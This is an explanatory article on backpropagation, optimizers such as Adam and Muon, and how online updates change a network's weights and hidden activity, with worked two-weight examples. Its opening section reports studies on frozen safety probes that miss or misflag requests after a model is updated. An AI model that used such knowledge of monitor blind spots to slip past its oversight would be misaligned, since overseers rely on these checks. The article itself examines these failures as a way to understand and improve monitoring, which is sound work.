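# Backpropagation and how trained networks change under online updates

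## Networks, weights and online updates

Backpropagation is the standard algorithm for training artificial neural networks. For each adjustable number in a network, it computes how the network's error would change if that number changed slightly. Gradient descent then shifts every number a little in the direction that lowers the error. Developers repeat these two steps over a large collection of examples until the network performs well, and then they usually stop. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) described it as almost universal practice to change the numbers during training and keep them constant while people use the network. Developers can resume training later on new data, but by then other software may depend on the network as it was.

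Suppose a company runs a language model with a small classifier that uses the model's internal activity to flag harmful requests. The company then updates the model on new data. The new version passes every test the old one passed, so the company deploys it without changing the classifier. The classifier may now misclassify requests it used to classify correctly.

Something close to this happens with real models. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained classifiers of this sort, known as probes, on two open language models of about 2 billion and 7 billion parameters, then froze the probes and changed the models. After fine-tuning with LoRA, which saves compute by training only a small set of added weights, about 43% of the probe tests showed a large drop in performance. Storing the weights at lower numerical precision caused such a drop in fewer than 4% of tests.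 Fresh probes trained on a sample of the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance, so the information had mostly survived in a form the old probes could not detect. Duan did not report how the updated models scored on ordinary tests, so the study does not measure the first half of the company's story.

Testing the probe itself can also fail to reveal the problem. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, followed frozen probes across public model releases. In the worst case, the share of harmless prompts that the probe flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The usual summary score, which measures how reliably harmful prompts rank above harmless ones, changed by less than 0.006 in every case in their main set.

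Probes don't always fail when a model is updated. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) covers models trained further on another model's outputs. The internal direction that the probes relied on had turned by 30 to 35 degrees, but their ranking scores changed by only about 0.01. An explanation therefore has to account for the probes that keep working as well as the ones that fail. It starts with what an update changes and what it can leave unchanged, and a network with two weights can show most of this.

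### A function computed in layers

A neural network is a function that takes in a list of numbers and returns another. For an image the input might be pixel brightnesses; for a language model it is a numerical code for each token, a word or piece of a word. The network computes its answer in layers. Each layer takes the numbers that the previous layer produced, forms weighted sums of them, and passes each sum through a simple bent or curved function:

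next layer = σ(W · previous layer + b)

Here W is a table of weights, b is a list of constants (biases) to add, and σ is the nonlinear function, called the activation function. A common choice is ReLU, which returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Without a nonlinear function, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum. The weights and biases together are the network's parameters, written θ, and "weights" is usually shorthand for all of them.

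The numbers that flow between layers are activations. Unlike the weights, they change with each new input. The pattern of activations that an input produces is the network's representation of that input. *Learning Representations by Back-Propagating Errors* (Rumelhart et al., 1986), the paper that popularised backpropagation, reported that the units between input and output "come to represent important features of the task domain", although nobody had specified those features. These patterns are large in modern language models. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026) gives 4,096 numbers per token for Llama 3. A probe takes such a list of numbers as input and has its own weights, which are fitted to the model as it is at one point in time.

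### The two-weight network

The smallest network that shows the effects of interest has one input, one hidden unit and one output:

f(x) = u · ReLU(w · x)

The input x is a single number. The network multiplies it by the first weight, w, and applies ReLU to get the hidden activity h = ReLU(w · x). This one number is the network's whole representation of the input. The network then multiplies h by the second weight, u, to get the output. There are no biases. With w = 1 and u = 2, the input 3 produces h = 3 and the output 6, and the input −3 produces h = 0 and the output 0.

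Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. For one example with input x and correct answer y, a convenient loss is half the squared error, ½(f(x) − y)². Suppose u = 2, w = 1, and the example is x = 1 with correct answer 3. The network returns 2, so the loss is 0.5. Raising u from 2 to 2.01 lowers the loss by about 0.01, a rate of −1 per unit of u. Raising w from 1 to 1.01 lowers it by about 0.02, a rate of −2 per unit of w. The pair (−1, −2) is the gradient, the list of rates at which the loss changes as each weight changes.

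Finding the rates by nudging one weight at a time would be impractical with billions of weights, so backpropagation computes them all in a single backward pass through the network. Gradient descent then subtracts from each weight its rate times a small number, the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1, u becomes 2.1 and w becomes 1.2. The output for x = 1 rises from 2 to 2.52, and the loss falls from 0.5 to about 0.12. The hidden activity h for the same input also changes, from 1 to 1.2, although the loss contains no term for h and the example gave no target for it.

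### Weights, function and loss

People often say that "the model changed" or "the model stayed the same" without saying at which level. The weights are a list of numbers. The function is the complete rule from inputs to outputs that those numbers produce. The loss is one number, which depends on the function and on some particular data. As Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, set it out, the loss is the network's output followed by a measure of discrepancy from the right answer. Each step from weights to function to loss discards information, as three settings of the two-weight network show:

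| u | w | Function for positive x | h at x = 1 | Loss on x = 1, y = 2 | Loss on x = −1, y = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2x | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2x | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 5x | 1 | 4.5 | 0 |

The settings (2, 1) and (1, 2) compute the same function, for negative inputs as well, because ReLU(c · w · x) equals c · ReLU(w · x) for any positive c. Multiplying w by c and dividing u by c therefore does not change the output. The survey by Zhao, Walters and Yu lists this rescaling among many symmetries, which are changes to the weights that leave every output unchanged. Another symmetry is swapping two hidden units along with all their connections, which is possible in any layer with more than one unit.

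A simple probe on the hidden unit sounds an alarm when h reaches 4. The alarm sounds for inputs of 4 and above at (2, 1), but for inputs of 2 and above at (1, 2), even though the two networks give the same output for every input. This matches the company's case, and the arithmetic fills in the half that was missing there.

The settings (2, 1) and (5, 1) compute different functions, but both have zero loss on the example x = −1, because ReLU returns zero there and the output is zero whatever the value of u. Only examples with a positive input can distinguish them. Different networks can also have equal losses that are not zero. On x = 1 with correct answer 2, a network that returns 1 and a network that returns 3 both have a loss of 0.5, although the first output is too low and the second is too high.

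Lanzillotta and Hofmann (2026), in *Flat oceans*, distinguish weight settings that give the same outputs on every possible input from those that give the same outputs on every example in a given dataset. The second condition is weaker than the first but stronger than having the same loss. Many more settings can meet it, and the paper reports wide regions of them around trained networks. In one network with 64 units per layer, the weights could typically move about 300 times as far along directions Lanzillotta and Hofmann had constructed as along generic ones before the outputs on the data changed appreciably. A test suite is also a dataset, so even if an updated model gives identical answers to every question in the suite, its answers to other questions may have changed, and so may its weights and activations.

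### Learning from a dataset and learning from a stream

In ordinary training, the developer collects the data first, shuffles it, and draws small batches from it, often passing through the whole set many times. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each gradient on one batch. Shuffling matters because it keeps every kind of example coming back, so if a step on one batch makes the network's answers on another worse, a later step may correct them.

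An online update changes the weights using newly arriving data, after the network has finished its original training or gone into use. *Unlearning-based sliding window for continual learning under concept drift* (2026) gives the bare form, which in plain notation is

θ_new = A(θ_old, D)

where D is the latest chunk of data and A is the update rule, for instance one or more steps of gradient descent. The formula has no place for earlier data. Whatever the network gained from past examples must survive inside θ_old, unless the developer deliberately keeps some of them. Many methods do keep a small store, or buffer; in the setting that *CLeAN* (2026) describes, everything outside the buffer becomes inaccessible once new data arrives.

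According to *Streaming Continual Learning for Unified Adaptive Intelligence in Dynamic Environments* (2026), research on continual learning usually gives the network large portions of data that it can revisit for as long as it needs, whereas streaming research expects it to learn in a single pass. Language-model providers are closer to the continual-learning setup. Krishnamurthy describes central updates weeks to months apart, with no learning after each conversation, though some other deployed systems update far more often.

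The data may also change in kind, and Cossu, Giannini and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways this happens in *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning*. In a virtual drift, new sorts of input appear but the old answers remain correct, as when a stream that has contained only inputs between 0 and 1 begins to include inputs around 10. In a real drift, the correct answer to a familiar input changes, so that x = 1 used to call for 2 and now calls for 3. Forgetting old answers is therefore a fault after a virtual drift, but after a real drift the network should forget those that have become wrong. Both terms describe changes in the data, whereas representational drift is a lasting change inside the network while its performance holds steady, and it can occur without either.

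*Prediction-Oriented Subsampling from Data Streams* (2025) argues that the basic problems of learning from a stream remain even when the source of the data never changes. Dohare and colleagues wrote in 2024 that simply continuing to train a network on new data tended to have too large or too small an effect, and that the most common way to absorb a substantial amount of new data was to discard the network and train another from scratch on old and new data together.

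### Reading a prompt is not an update

A language model can also appear to learn when a user puts examples or facts into its prompt, and it may then perform a task that it handled badly a moment earlier. Its weights stay the same, but the added text changes its activations and therefore its answer. Krishnamurthy notes that text stops influencing the output directly once it falls outside the context window, the stretch of recent text that the model can process.

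The effect of a prompt can look exactly like a weight change. Suppose a layer with weight w receives the number a without the prompt and a + δ with it. With the prompt, the layer computes w · (a + δ), which equals (w + wδ/a) · a. A layer with weight w + wδ/a would therefore produce the same result without the prompt. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) proves the corresponding statement for the blocks of a transformer, the design behind current language models, and gives an exact formula for the equivalent change. It states explicitly that the hardware never performs this change. The change also depends on the token the model is processing, since a appears in the formula, so no single new set of weights accounts for the model's behaviour. An online update, by contrast, produces one new set of weights, which the model uses for every later user, whatever their prompt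 contains.

### Two meanings of a fixed interface

A network's interface is the part of its behavior that can be observed from outside. In the loose sense, an interface is fixed if the network accepts the same form of input and returns the same form of output. Duan's updates meet this condition by definition, because the updated models keep the "same architecture and tokenizer interface" (the tokenizer is the component that cuts text into tokens). The two-weight network meets it at every setting of u and w, since it always takes a number and returns a number.

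Strictly, the interface is fixed only if the network also gives the same outputs. Language models usually pick their words at random from a set of probabilities, so those probabilities must stay the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) follows a definition under which two services are equivalent only if they have the same distribution of responses for every prompt. This standard is strict enough that one step of fine-tuning can violate it. The paper's experiments detected changes that small by sending the single letter "x" and comparing the probabilities of the first token in the reply.

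Customers have no guarantee that the model behind a web address stays unchanged, as *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) points out, though they often assume it does. Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 such addresses every hour for more than four months and found nine likely changes across 14 addresses at one provider. Some of these may have come from new hardware or software, because the method detects changes in outputs but not their cause.

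So a claim that an update "left the interface alone" could mean that old programs still run or, far more strictly, that every output is unchanged. Even the stricter meaning allows hidden activity to change. Moving the two-weight network from (2, 1) to (1, 2) leaves every output the same but doubles the hidden activity h for every positive input.

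## How backpropagation computes an update

When developers train a real network, a program calculates the new weights from examples, rather than someone picking them by hand as in the move from (2, 1) to (1, 2). First, backpropagation finds the gradient. Then a second procedure, the optimizer, turns the gradient into a change of weights. Different optimizers can turn the same gradient into quite different changes.

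### The backward pass

The calculation for one example starts with an ordinary forward pass. Number the layers from 1 to K and call the input a(0). Layer k computes

z(k) = W(k) · a(k−1) + b(k)

a(k) = σ(z(k))

so z(k) is the layer's list of weighted sums and a(k) is its list of activations. The program stores all these lists, because it will need them on the way back. It then compares the output a(K) with the correct answer to get the loss.

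Next, the program works out an error signal for every unit. The error signal, written δ, is the rate at which the loss changes as that unit's weighted sum changes:

δ(k) = ∂loss/∂z(k)

*How the backpropagation algorithm works*, from the online textbook Neural Networks and Deep Learning, explains δ with a thought experiment in which someone adds a small amount to any one unit's weighted sum. A small addition of the right sign lowers the loss a good deal if δ is large at that unit, but no small addition makes much difference if δ is near zero.

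The output layer comes first. A small change in an output unit's weighted sum changes its activation at the rate σ′, the slope of the activation function at that point. The change in activation then changes the loss at the rate ∂loss/∂a. By the chain rule of calculus, the two rates multiply:

δ(K) = ∂loss/∂a(K) ⊙ σ′(z(K))

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry. If the loss is half the squared error, ∂loss/∂a(K) is the output minus the correct answer.

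A unit in an earlier layer affects the loss only through the units it feeds in the next layer. If its activation rises slightly, each of those units' weighted sums rises by that amount times the connecting weight, and the error signals already computed give the effect on the loss. Adding up these effects and multiplying by the unit's own slope gives

δ(k) = (W(k+1)ᵀ · δ(k+1)) ⊙ σ′(z(k))

Wᵀ, the transpose of W, is the same table with its rows and columns swapped. The program uses W in the forward pass to compute the next layer's activations, and Wᵀ in the backward pass to send error signals back through the same connections. It applies this formula one layer at a time until it reaches the first layer.

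The gradient for the weights then takes one more multiplication. A weight multiplies the activation coming into it, so raising the weight slightly raises the next weighted sum in proportion to that activation. Therefore

∂loss/∂W(k) = δ(k) · a(k−1)ᵀ

∂loss/∂b(k) = δ(k)

The gradient for a single weight is the error signal at the unit the weight feeds into, multiplied by the activity coming in through that weight. If either number is zero, so is the gradient. For a batch, the program averages the gradients of the individual examples.

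### A worked example

For example, if the two-weight network has u = 3 and w = 0.5, and the input is x = 2 with correct answer 1, the weighted sum in the forward pass is 0.5 × 2 = 1. ReLU leaves it unchanged, so h = 1, and the output is 3 × 1 = 3. The loss is ½(3 − 1)² = 2.

The backward pass starts at the output, which has no activation function, so its error signal is the output minus the answer, or 2. The gradient for u is this signal times the incoming activity h, or 2 × 1 = 2. Multiplying the output's error signal by u gives 2 × 3 = 6. ReLU has a slope of 1 for positive sums, so the hidden unit's error signal is also 6. The gradient for w is the hidden unit's error signal times the incoming activity x, or 6 × 2 = 12.

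With a learning rate of 0.01, gradient descent subtracts 0.02 from u and 0.12 from w, leaving u = 2.98 and w = 0.38. The hidden activity for x = 2 falls from 1 to 0.76, the output falls from 3 to about 2.26, and the loss falls from 2 to about 0.80.

The gradient also gives a first-order prediction of how far the loss will fall, which is the sum of each weight's rate times the distance the weight moves: 2 × 0.02 + 12 × 0.12 = 1.48. The loss actually falls by 1.20. The prediction is too large because it treats the rates as constant, but they shrink during the step as the output approaches the answer, from (2, 12) to about (0.96, 7.54). The mismatch grows with the size of the step, which is one reason the learning rate has to be small.

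For the input x = −2, the weighted sum is −1, so h is zero and the slope of ReLU is zero too. Both gradients are therefore zero, so gradient descent on this example will not change either weight, however wrong the network's output is.

### Why the calculation is cheap

Finding the gradient by nudging each weight in turn takes a million and one forward passes per example for a network with a million weights, according to *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*. Backpropagation needs one forward pass and one backward pass. The backward pass takes about as much computation as the forward pass because it mostly multiplies by the same weight matrices, transposed.

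Nudging is also less accurate. *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015) explains that a large nudge approximates the slope poorly, while a very small one loses digits to rounding. Backpropagation computes the derivatives to the machine's full precision.

Backpropagation is efficient because it reuses intermediate results. A weight in an early layer can affect the loss along many paths through the units above it. If the weight's unit is followed by five hidden layers of 100 units each and a single output, there are 100⁵, or ten billion, such paths. The gradient is a sum over all of them, but backpropagation doesn't have to list them, because each unit's error signal already contains the total for every path from that unit to the loss. Every weight below the unit reuses that total.

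Griewank states the general result, which he calls the cheap gradient principle, in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?* (2012). For any calculation that ends in a single number, computing the whole gradient takes at most a fixed multiple of the operations needed for the calculation itself, however many inputs there are. The multiple is 3 if the calculation consists of additions and multiplications and only the multiplications are counted.

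The computation backpropagation needs generally grows in proportion to the number of outputs, so finding how each of 1,000 outputs responds to each weight can take about 1,000 times as much computation as for one output. Training avoids this extra computation by combining all the outputs into one loss before computing any derivatives.

The chain rule can also be applied in the forward direction, starting from a weight and following its effects up to the loss. This forward mode needs a separate pass for each weight. According to *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024), it is used to train neural networks only when a recurrent network, which feeds its own earlier activity back in as input, learns from a continuing stream of data. The backward method cannot be used there because it has to start from the end of the calculation.

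The backward pass requires extra memory. Calculating each weight's gradient uses the activation that entered that weight on the forward pass, so the program has to keep these activations until the backward pass reaches that layer. When a simple layered network is run without training, the program can discard each layer's activations as soon as the next layer has used them. *Dive into Big Model Training* (2022) reports that common training software stores all activations by default and frees them during the backward pass.

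Developers can reduce this memory use by doing extra computation. In checkpointing, the program stores activations only at certain layers and recomputes the others when it needs them. For a network of 100 layers cut into 10 segments, it might hold about 20 layers' activations at once instead of 100, but it must do roughly one more forward pass. *Training Deep Nets with Sublinear Memory Cost* (2016) brought this method to deep networks in general, though it already existed in other fields that compute derivatives.

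### Where the method came from

Several people discovered the backward calculation independently, some for purposes unrelated to learning. Seppo Linnainmaa told Griewank that the idea came to him in a Copenhagen park in 1970. He was studying how rounding errors in a long calculation affect its result, and he used what mathematicians now call the reverse mode of automatic differentiation. He did not promote it as an efficient way to compute gradients, and it attracted little attention at the time. Griewank also credits Gerardi Ostrowski, who used the method in chemical engineering about five years before Linnainmaa.

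Paul Werbos applied backpropagation to neural networks in work published in 1982. Rumelhart et al., who popularised it in 1986, noted that David Parker and Yann Le Cun had independently found variants of it. They also thought it was an implausible model of learning in brains and suggested looking for more biologically plausible methods.

Rumelhart et al. used "back-propagation" for the whole learning procedure, and many people still do. Strictly, the name covers only the calculation of the gradient, which Linnainmaa could use without training anything. The learning procedure also includes the optimizer. Rumelhart et al. described several ways to update the weights, including after every example or after summing the gradients over the whole dataset. Updating after every example saves memory because the program does not have to store a running total, but their experiments used the sum.

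### From gradient to step

Write g for the gradient and η for the learning rate. SGD, the simplest optimizer, is then:

θ ← θ − ηg

Rumelhart et al. improved on this with momentum, which adds a fraction α of the previous step to the new one:

step ← −ηg + α · previous step

θ ← θ + step

With momentum, successive steps in the same direction grow larger, and steps that alternate in direction partly cancel. A weight can therefore move opposite to the step its current gradient alone would produce. Suppose the two-weight network is at (3, 0.5) with gradient (2, 12), and its previous step raised u by 0.05 and w by 0.10. With α = 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.01, u changes by −0.02 + 0.045 = +0.025, although the current gradient alone would lower it.

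Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014) introduced in *Adam*, also adjusts the step size for each weight separately. It keeps a running average of the gradient, m, and a running average of its square, v:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

θ ← θ − η · m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

The usual settings are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Both averages start at zero, which makes them too small at first. The corrected versions are m̂ = m / (1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ = v / (1 − β₂ᵗ), where t is the number of steps so far.

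On Adam's first step, m̂ equals g and v̂ equals g², so m̂/√v̂ is 1 or −1 and every weight with a nonzero gradient moves by almost exactly the learning rate. In the example, w moves six times as far as u under SGD, but they move equally far under Adam. Multiplying the loss by 100 would make SGD's step 100 times longer and leave Adam's practically unchanged.

Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, in addition to the change from the gradient. For SGD this gives

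θ ← (1 − λ)θ − ηg

In one experiment, Rumelhart et al. shrank every weight by 0.2% after each update to make the weights easier to interpret. After long training, this decay balanced the gradient, so only weights that helped reduce the error stayed large.

With SGD, adding a penalty on the squared size of the weights to the loss has the same effect as weight decay, provided its strength is set to match. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, proved that this equivalence fails for Adam. Adam divides the penalty's gradient by √v̂ along with everything else, so weights with large gradients shrink less than they should. The two-weight network gives an extreme case. On Adam's first step only the sign of the gradient matters, and a small penalty does not change the sign of either 2 or 12, so it has no effect at all. Loshchilov and Hutter's version, AdamW, applies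 the decay outside the division:

θ ← θ − η · m̂ / (√v̂ + ε) − ηλθ

*Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (2019) reported a 15% relative improvement in test error on image recognition when Adam used decoupled weight decay instead of an L2 penalty. For language models, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.1 as a typical value of the weight decay coefficient λ.

The table applies each rule once to the same weights, (3, 0.5), and the same gradient, (2, 12), with a learning rate of 0.01.

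| Rule | Change in u | Change in w | h at x = 2 | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | −0.020 | −0.120 | 0.760 | 0.80 |
| Momentum, after the earlier step above | +0.025 | −0.030 | 0.940 | 1.70 |
| SGD with 0.2% weight decay | −0.026 | −0.121 | 0.758 | 0.79 |
| Adam, first step | −0.010 | −0.010 | 0.980 | 1.86 |
| AdamW, first step, λ = 0.1 | −0.013 | −0.0105 | 0.979 | 1.85 |

The losses show that the gradient alone does not determine the new weights, outputs or hidden activity. They are not a fair basis for ranking the optimizers, because a learning rate that suits one may be far too small for another.

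These differences can persist to the end of training. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (Qu, Huang and Horvath, 2026) compares Adam, still the dominant optimizer for large language models, with Muon, a newer one used for models such as Kimi K2. Muon treats each table of weights as a whole and adjusts the step so that it is about equally strong in every direction. Qu and colleagues proved that Muon and a simplified form of Adam reach different solutions when a single layer without an activation function starts from zero weights and learns one example. If the input is (2, 1) and the answer is 3, their formulas give weights of (1.2, 0.6) for Muon and (1, 1) for the simplified Adam. Both networks return 3 for that input, but for the input (1, 0), the one trained with Muon returns 1.2 and the other returns 1.

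In the same paper, Qu and colleagues tested whether the choice of optimizer matters when fine-tuning a trained model. They trained two language models of 561 million parameters, one with Adam and one with Muon, and then fine-tuned each model with both optimizers. Each model did slightly better when fine-tuned with the optimizer used in its original training. The gap was larger for Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model originally trained with Adam. After fine-tuning on mathematics, it answered 61.7% of test questions correctly with Adam and 57.4% with Muon. Restricting the update with LoRA nearly closed that gap. Qu and colleagues think a mismatched optimizer disrupts what the model has already learned. Mismatched models did best with smaller learning rates, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

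### What an optimizer carries over

Plain SGD needs nothing from one step to the next except the weights. Momentum needs the previous step. Adam needs m and v for every weight, as well as the step count, so its stored state contains twice as many numbers as the model itself. If s stands for this state, a full description of an online update is

(θ_new, s_new) = A(θ_old, s_old, D)

Two copies of a model with identical weights can therefore respond differently to the same new data if their optimizer states differ.

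A developer who has only a model's weights must restart Adam with both averages at zero. The first step then moves every weight with a nonzero gradient by nearly the full learning rate, even if the gradients are tiny. In the two-weight network, a gradient of (0.002, 0.012) would produce the same first step as (2, 12). Later in a long training run, by contrast, Kingma and Ba expect Adam's steps to shrink near a good solution, because gradients from different batches increasingly point in different directions. They cancel in m, while their squares still add up in v. A developer can limit the effect of a restart by starting with a lower learning rate.

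Switching optimizers partway through training raises the same difficulty. *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* (2026) describes language-model runs that start with Muon and finish with AdamW. Muon does not keep AdamW's two averages, so the researchers constructed starting values for them from Muon's momentum and calibrated gradients.

### What enters the update

The gradient depends on the current weights, the current batch and the loss. The correct answer enters the backward pass only at the output, so the fall in h from 1 to 0.76 in the worked example was a side effect of correcting the output.

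The gradient depends on the individual weights, so two networks that compute the same function can learn differently from the same example. The two-weight network computes the same function at u = 1.5 and w = 1 as at u = 3 and w = 0.5. But for x = 2 with correct answer 1, the gradient is (4, 6) at the first setting and (2, 12) at the second. After one SGD step at the same learning rate of 0.01, the outputs for x = 2 are about 2.74 and 2.26, respectively, and the two networks differ on every positive input.

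The SGD update formula has no term for earlier data, so the same weights and batch produce the same change whether the weights were trained on a million examples or set by hand. Momentum and Adam retain traces of earlier gradients, but these fade. With β₁ = 0.9, a gradient from 50 steps ago counts for about half a percent as much as the newest one in Adam's average m. Even a recent gradient gives only the direction the weights should have moved at that time, so it can't be used to check whether the network's old answers are still correct.

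Designers can add terms to the loss to preserve whatever they choose. Weight decay is one such term, but it pulls the weights toward zero rather than toward their earlier values. In the worked example, a designer could add ½(h − 1)² to the loss to keep the hidden activity near its original value. This penalty would not affect the first step, because h starts at 1, where the penalty's gradient is zero. After that step, with h at 0.76, the penalty would contribute −0.48 to the gradient for w, against 7.54 from the original loss. The weights u = 1 and w = 0.5 would minimize both terms, giving the correct output with h still at 1, but the original loss is the same for any weights that give that output.

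## What gradient descent guarantees about the loss

In the worked example, the gradient predicted too large a fall in the loss because the rates changed during the step. If there is a known limit to how quickly the rates can change, we can calculate in advance a minimum for how much of the predicted fall will occur. This result is the descent lemma, and most guarantees about gradient descent start from it.

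### The descent lemma

Suppose that moving the weights a distance d changes the gradient by at most βd, where β is a fixed number (unrelated to Adam's β₁ and β₂). Let g be the gradient at the start of a step and ‖g‖ its length. The full step is −ηg. At the start, the loss falls at a rate of η‖g‖² per full step. After a fraction s of the step, the weights have moved sη‖g‖, so the gradient has changed by at most βsη‖g‖, and the loss still falls at a rate of at least

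η‖g‖² − sη²β‖g‖²

Averaging over the whole step, with s running from 0 to 1, replaces s by ½. Therefore

new loss ≤ old loss − η(1 − ηβ/2)‖g‖²

The lemma, as Regis and Chewi (2026) state it in *Rod Flow*, guarantees that the loss falls if η is below 2/β and the gradient is not zero. The guaranteed fall is largest at η = 1/β, where it equals ‖g‖²/(2β).

In the worked example, with u = 3, w = 0.5, x = 2 and correct answer 1, β is about 38.7 along the step. The squared length of the gradient (2, 12) is 148. With a learning rate of 0.01, the lemma guarantees that the loss falls by at least 1.19, and the actual fall is 1.20.

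Adding up the guarantee over many steps limits how long the gradient can stay large. The total fall can't exceed the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss. After T steps at η = 1/β, the smallest squared gradient length so far is therefore at most

2β · gap / T

The length of the smallest gradient seen in T steps shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T, so guaranteeing a gradient one tenth as long takes 100 times as many steps. The smallest gradient may not be the latest one.

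SGD uses a noisy gradient computed from a batch. If the noise averages to zero and has variance σ², it adds η²βσ²/2 to the bound on the expected loss after each step. For η up to 1/β, the expected squared gradient length, averaged over T steps, is then at most

2 · gap / (ηT) + ηβσ²

More steps shrink the first term but not the second, so at a constant learning rate the guarantee stops improving at a level set by the noise. An individual step may also raise the loss. A smaller learning rate lowers that level but slows progress. If the number of steps T is known in advance, the best compromise is a learning rate proportional to 1/√T. The guaranteed bound on the gradient's length then shrinks only as T^(−1/4), so reducing it to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many steps.

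Another option is to reduce the learning rate during training. *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods* (2026) gives a common condition with two requirements. The learning rates must add up to infinity, so that the weights can move as far as necessary, and the squares of the rates must add up to a finite number, so that the accumulated noise stays limited. Rates proportional to 1/t meet both requirements, while rates proportional to 1/√t fail the second.

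### Stationary points that are not solutions

All these bounds are on the size of the gradient. They imply that gradient descent approaches a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, but they don't limit how high the loss is there.

In the worked example, if the learning rate is 0.1 instead of 0.01, the update changes u from 3 to 2.8 and w from 0.5 to −0.7. The weighted sum for x = 2 is now −1.4, so the hidden unit outputs h = 0 and both gradients are zero, as they already were for x = −2. The output stays at 0 and the loss at 0.5, although u = 1 and w = 0.5 would give zero loss. Only an example with a negative input could change the weights again.

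The loss did fall in that step, from 2 to 0.5. A learning rate of about 0.0275 would have taken it almost to zero, and any rate above about 0.042 makes w negative. The descent lemma doesn't cover the step at a rate of 0.1, because that rate is nearly twice 2/38.7 and because the gradient jumps where ReLU bends, so no finite β holds across that point. A small learning rate doesn't protect a network that starts with w = −0.7, because its gradient is zero from the beginning. The guarantee still holds for that network, since it requires no decrease in the loss when the gradient is zero.

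Saddle points are less of a problem. At a strict saddle, the gradient is zero but the loss curves downward in at least one direction. Removing ReLU from the two-weight network creates one at u = 0, w = 0, where raising both weights together lowers the loss. For a small learning rate, gradient descent reaches this point only if the starting weights satisfy w = −u exactly, which has probability zero for a random start. *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods* reports the general theorem that, under suitable smoothness conditions and with small enough constant steps, gradient descent from a random start avoids strict saddles with probability one.

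The theorem does not limit how many steps gradient descent can take. From u = w = 0.000001, with a learning rate of 0.01, the weights grow by about 2% per step and take about 580 steps to reach 0.1. The theorem also does not cover the silent unit, because the loss there is flat in every direction instead of curving downward. The silent region includes every negative w, so half of all starts land in it if w is equally likely to start positive or negative.

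Probably no efficient method can find good weights for every network and dataset. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest showed in 1988 that even for a network of three threshold units, deciding whether any weights classify a given set of examples correctly is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-complete problem in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The result concerns the hardest datasets, so it does not conflict with the success of training on ordinary data.

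### When zero loss is provable

Researchers have proved that gradient descent reaches zero training loss in some very wide networks. The proofs begin by treating each output as if it changed in proportion to the weights. With squared error and a single example, one step then multiplies the error, f(x) − y, by

1 − ηK

where K is the squared length of the output's gradient with respect to the weights. In the worked example K = 1² + 6² = 37. At a learning rate of 0.01 the error should shrink from 2 to 2 × 0.63 = 1.26, which is what happens to two decimal places.

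If K stays above some positive number and η is small enough, the error shrinks by at least a fixed proportion at every step and approaches zero. With many examples, K becomes a table with one row and one column per example, and its smallest eigenvalue has to stay positive. (An eigenvalue is the factor by which multiplying by the table scales a vector without turning it.) This condition can fail, as it does for the silent unit, where K drops to zero along with the activity.

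A wide network avoids the failure because thousands of hidden units contribute to each output. Each weight needs to move only slightly to correct an output, so few units switch on or off and K barely changes. The proofs typically assume random initial weights, a small learning rate, no duplicate inputs, and a width that grows as a power of the number of examples.

Practical networks are generally outside this regime. In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) note that the approximation is inaccurate at practical widths and learning rates because the network's internal features change as it learns. To test how long it stays accurate when restarted partway through training, they replaced a 150-million-parameter language model with its linear approximation at ten points in training, and each time continued for another 10% of the original budget. The approximation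 predicted the fall in loss to within 10% for at most 0.3% of the budget when started at the first point, and for the whole test period when started 90% of the way through training. It therefore described late training well, but by then the model had already learned most of what it would learn.

### The edge of stability

The descent lemma requires a learning rate η below 2/β, but in practice training often violates this. The sharpness, S, measures how fast the gradient changes in the direction where the loss curves most. It is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the table of second derivatives. On the loss ½Sx², each step multiplies x by 1 − ηS, so x shrinks only if S is below 2/η. With a learning rate of 0.1, that threshold is 20. At S = 19 the factor is −0.9, so x changes sign at every step but shrinks. At S = 21 the factor is −1.1, so the magnitude of x grows without limit.

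A neural network, by contrast, can keep improving after its sharpness reaches the threshold. In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) trained an image network on its whole dataset at every step, with a learning rate of 0.01 and therefore a threshold of 200. The sharpness climbed to 200 by around step 2,900. The weights then began to swing along the sharpest direction, and the swings grew until the loss rose. But training did not diverge. The sharpness dropped below 200, the swings died down, and the sharpness began to climb again. Over longer spans, the loss kept falling while the sharpness hovered near the threshold. Researchers call this regime the edge of stability. Why sharpness tends to rise remains unexplained.

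The drop in sharpness, however, has an explanation. Suppose the weights are displaced by x along the sharpest direction. The gradient there is approximately

gradient at the centre + xS · (sharpest direction) + ½x² · (gradient of S)

The middle term produces the swings and changes sign with x. The last term has the same sign whether x is positive or negative, so every step also moves the weights slightly toward lower sharpness. This effect grows with the square of the swing, so large swings reduce the sharpness that caused them.

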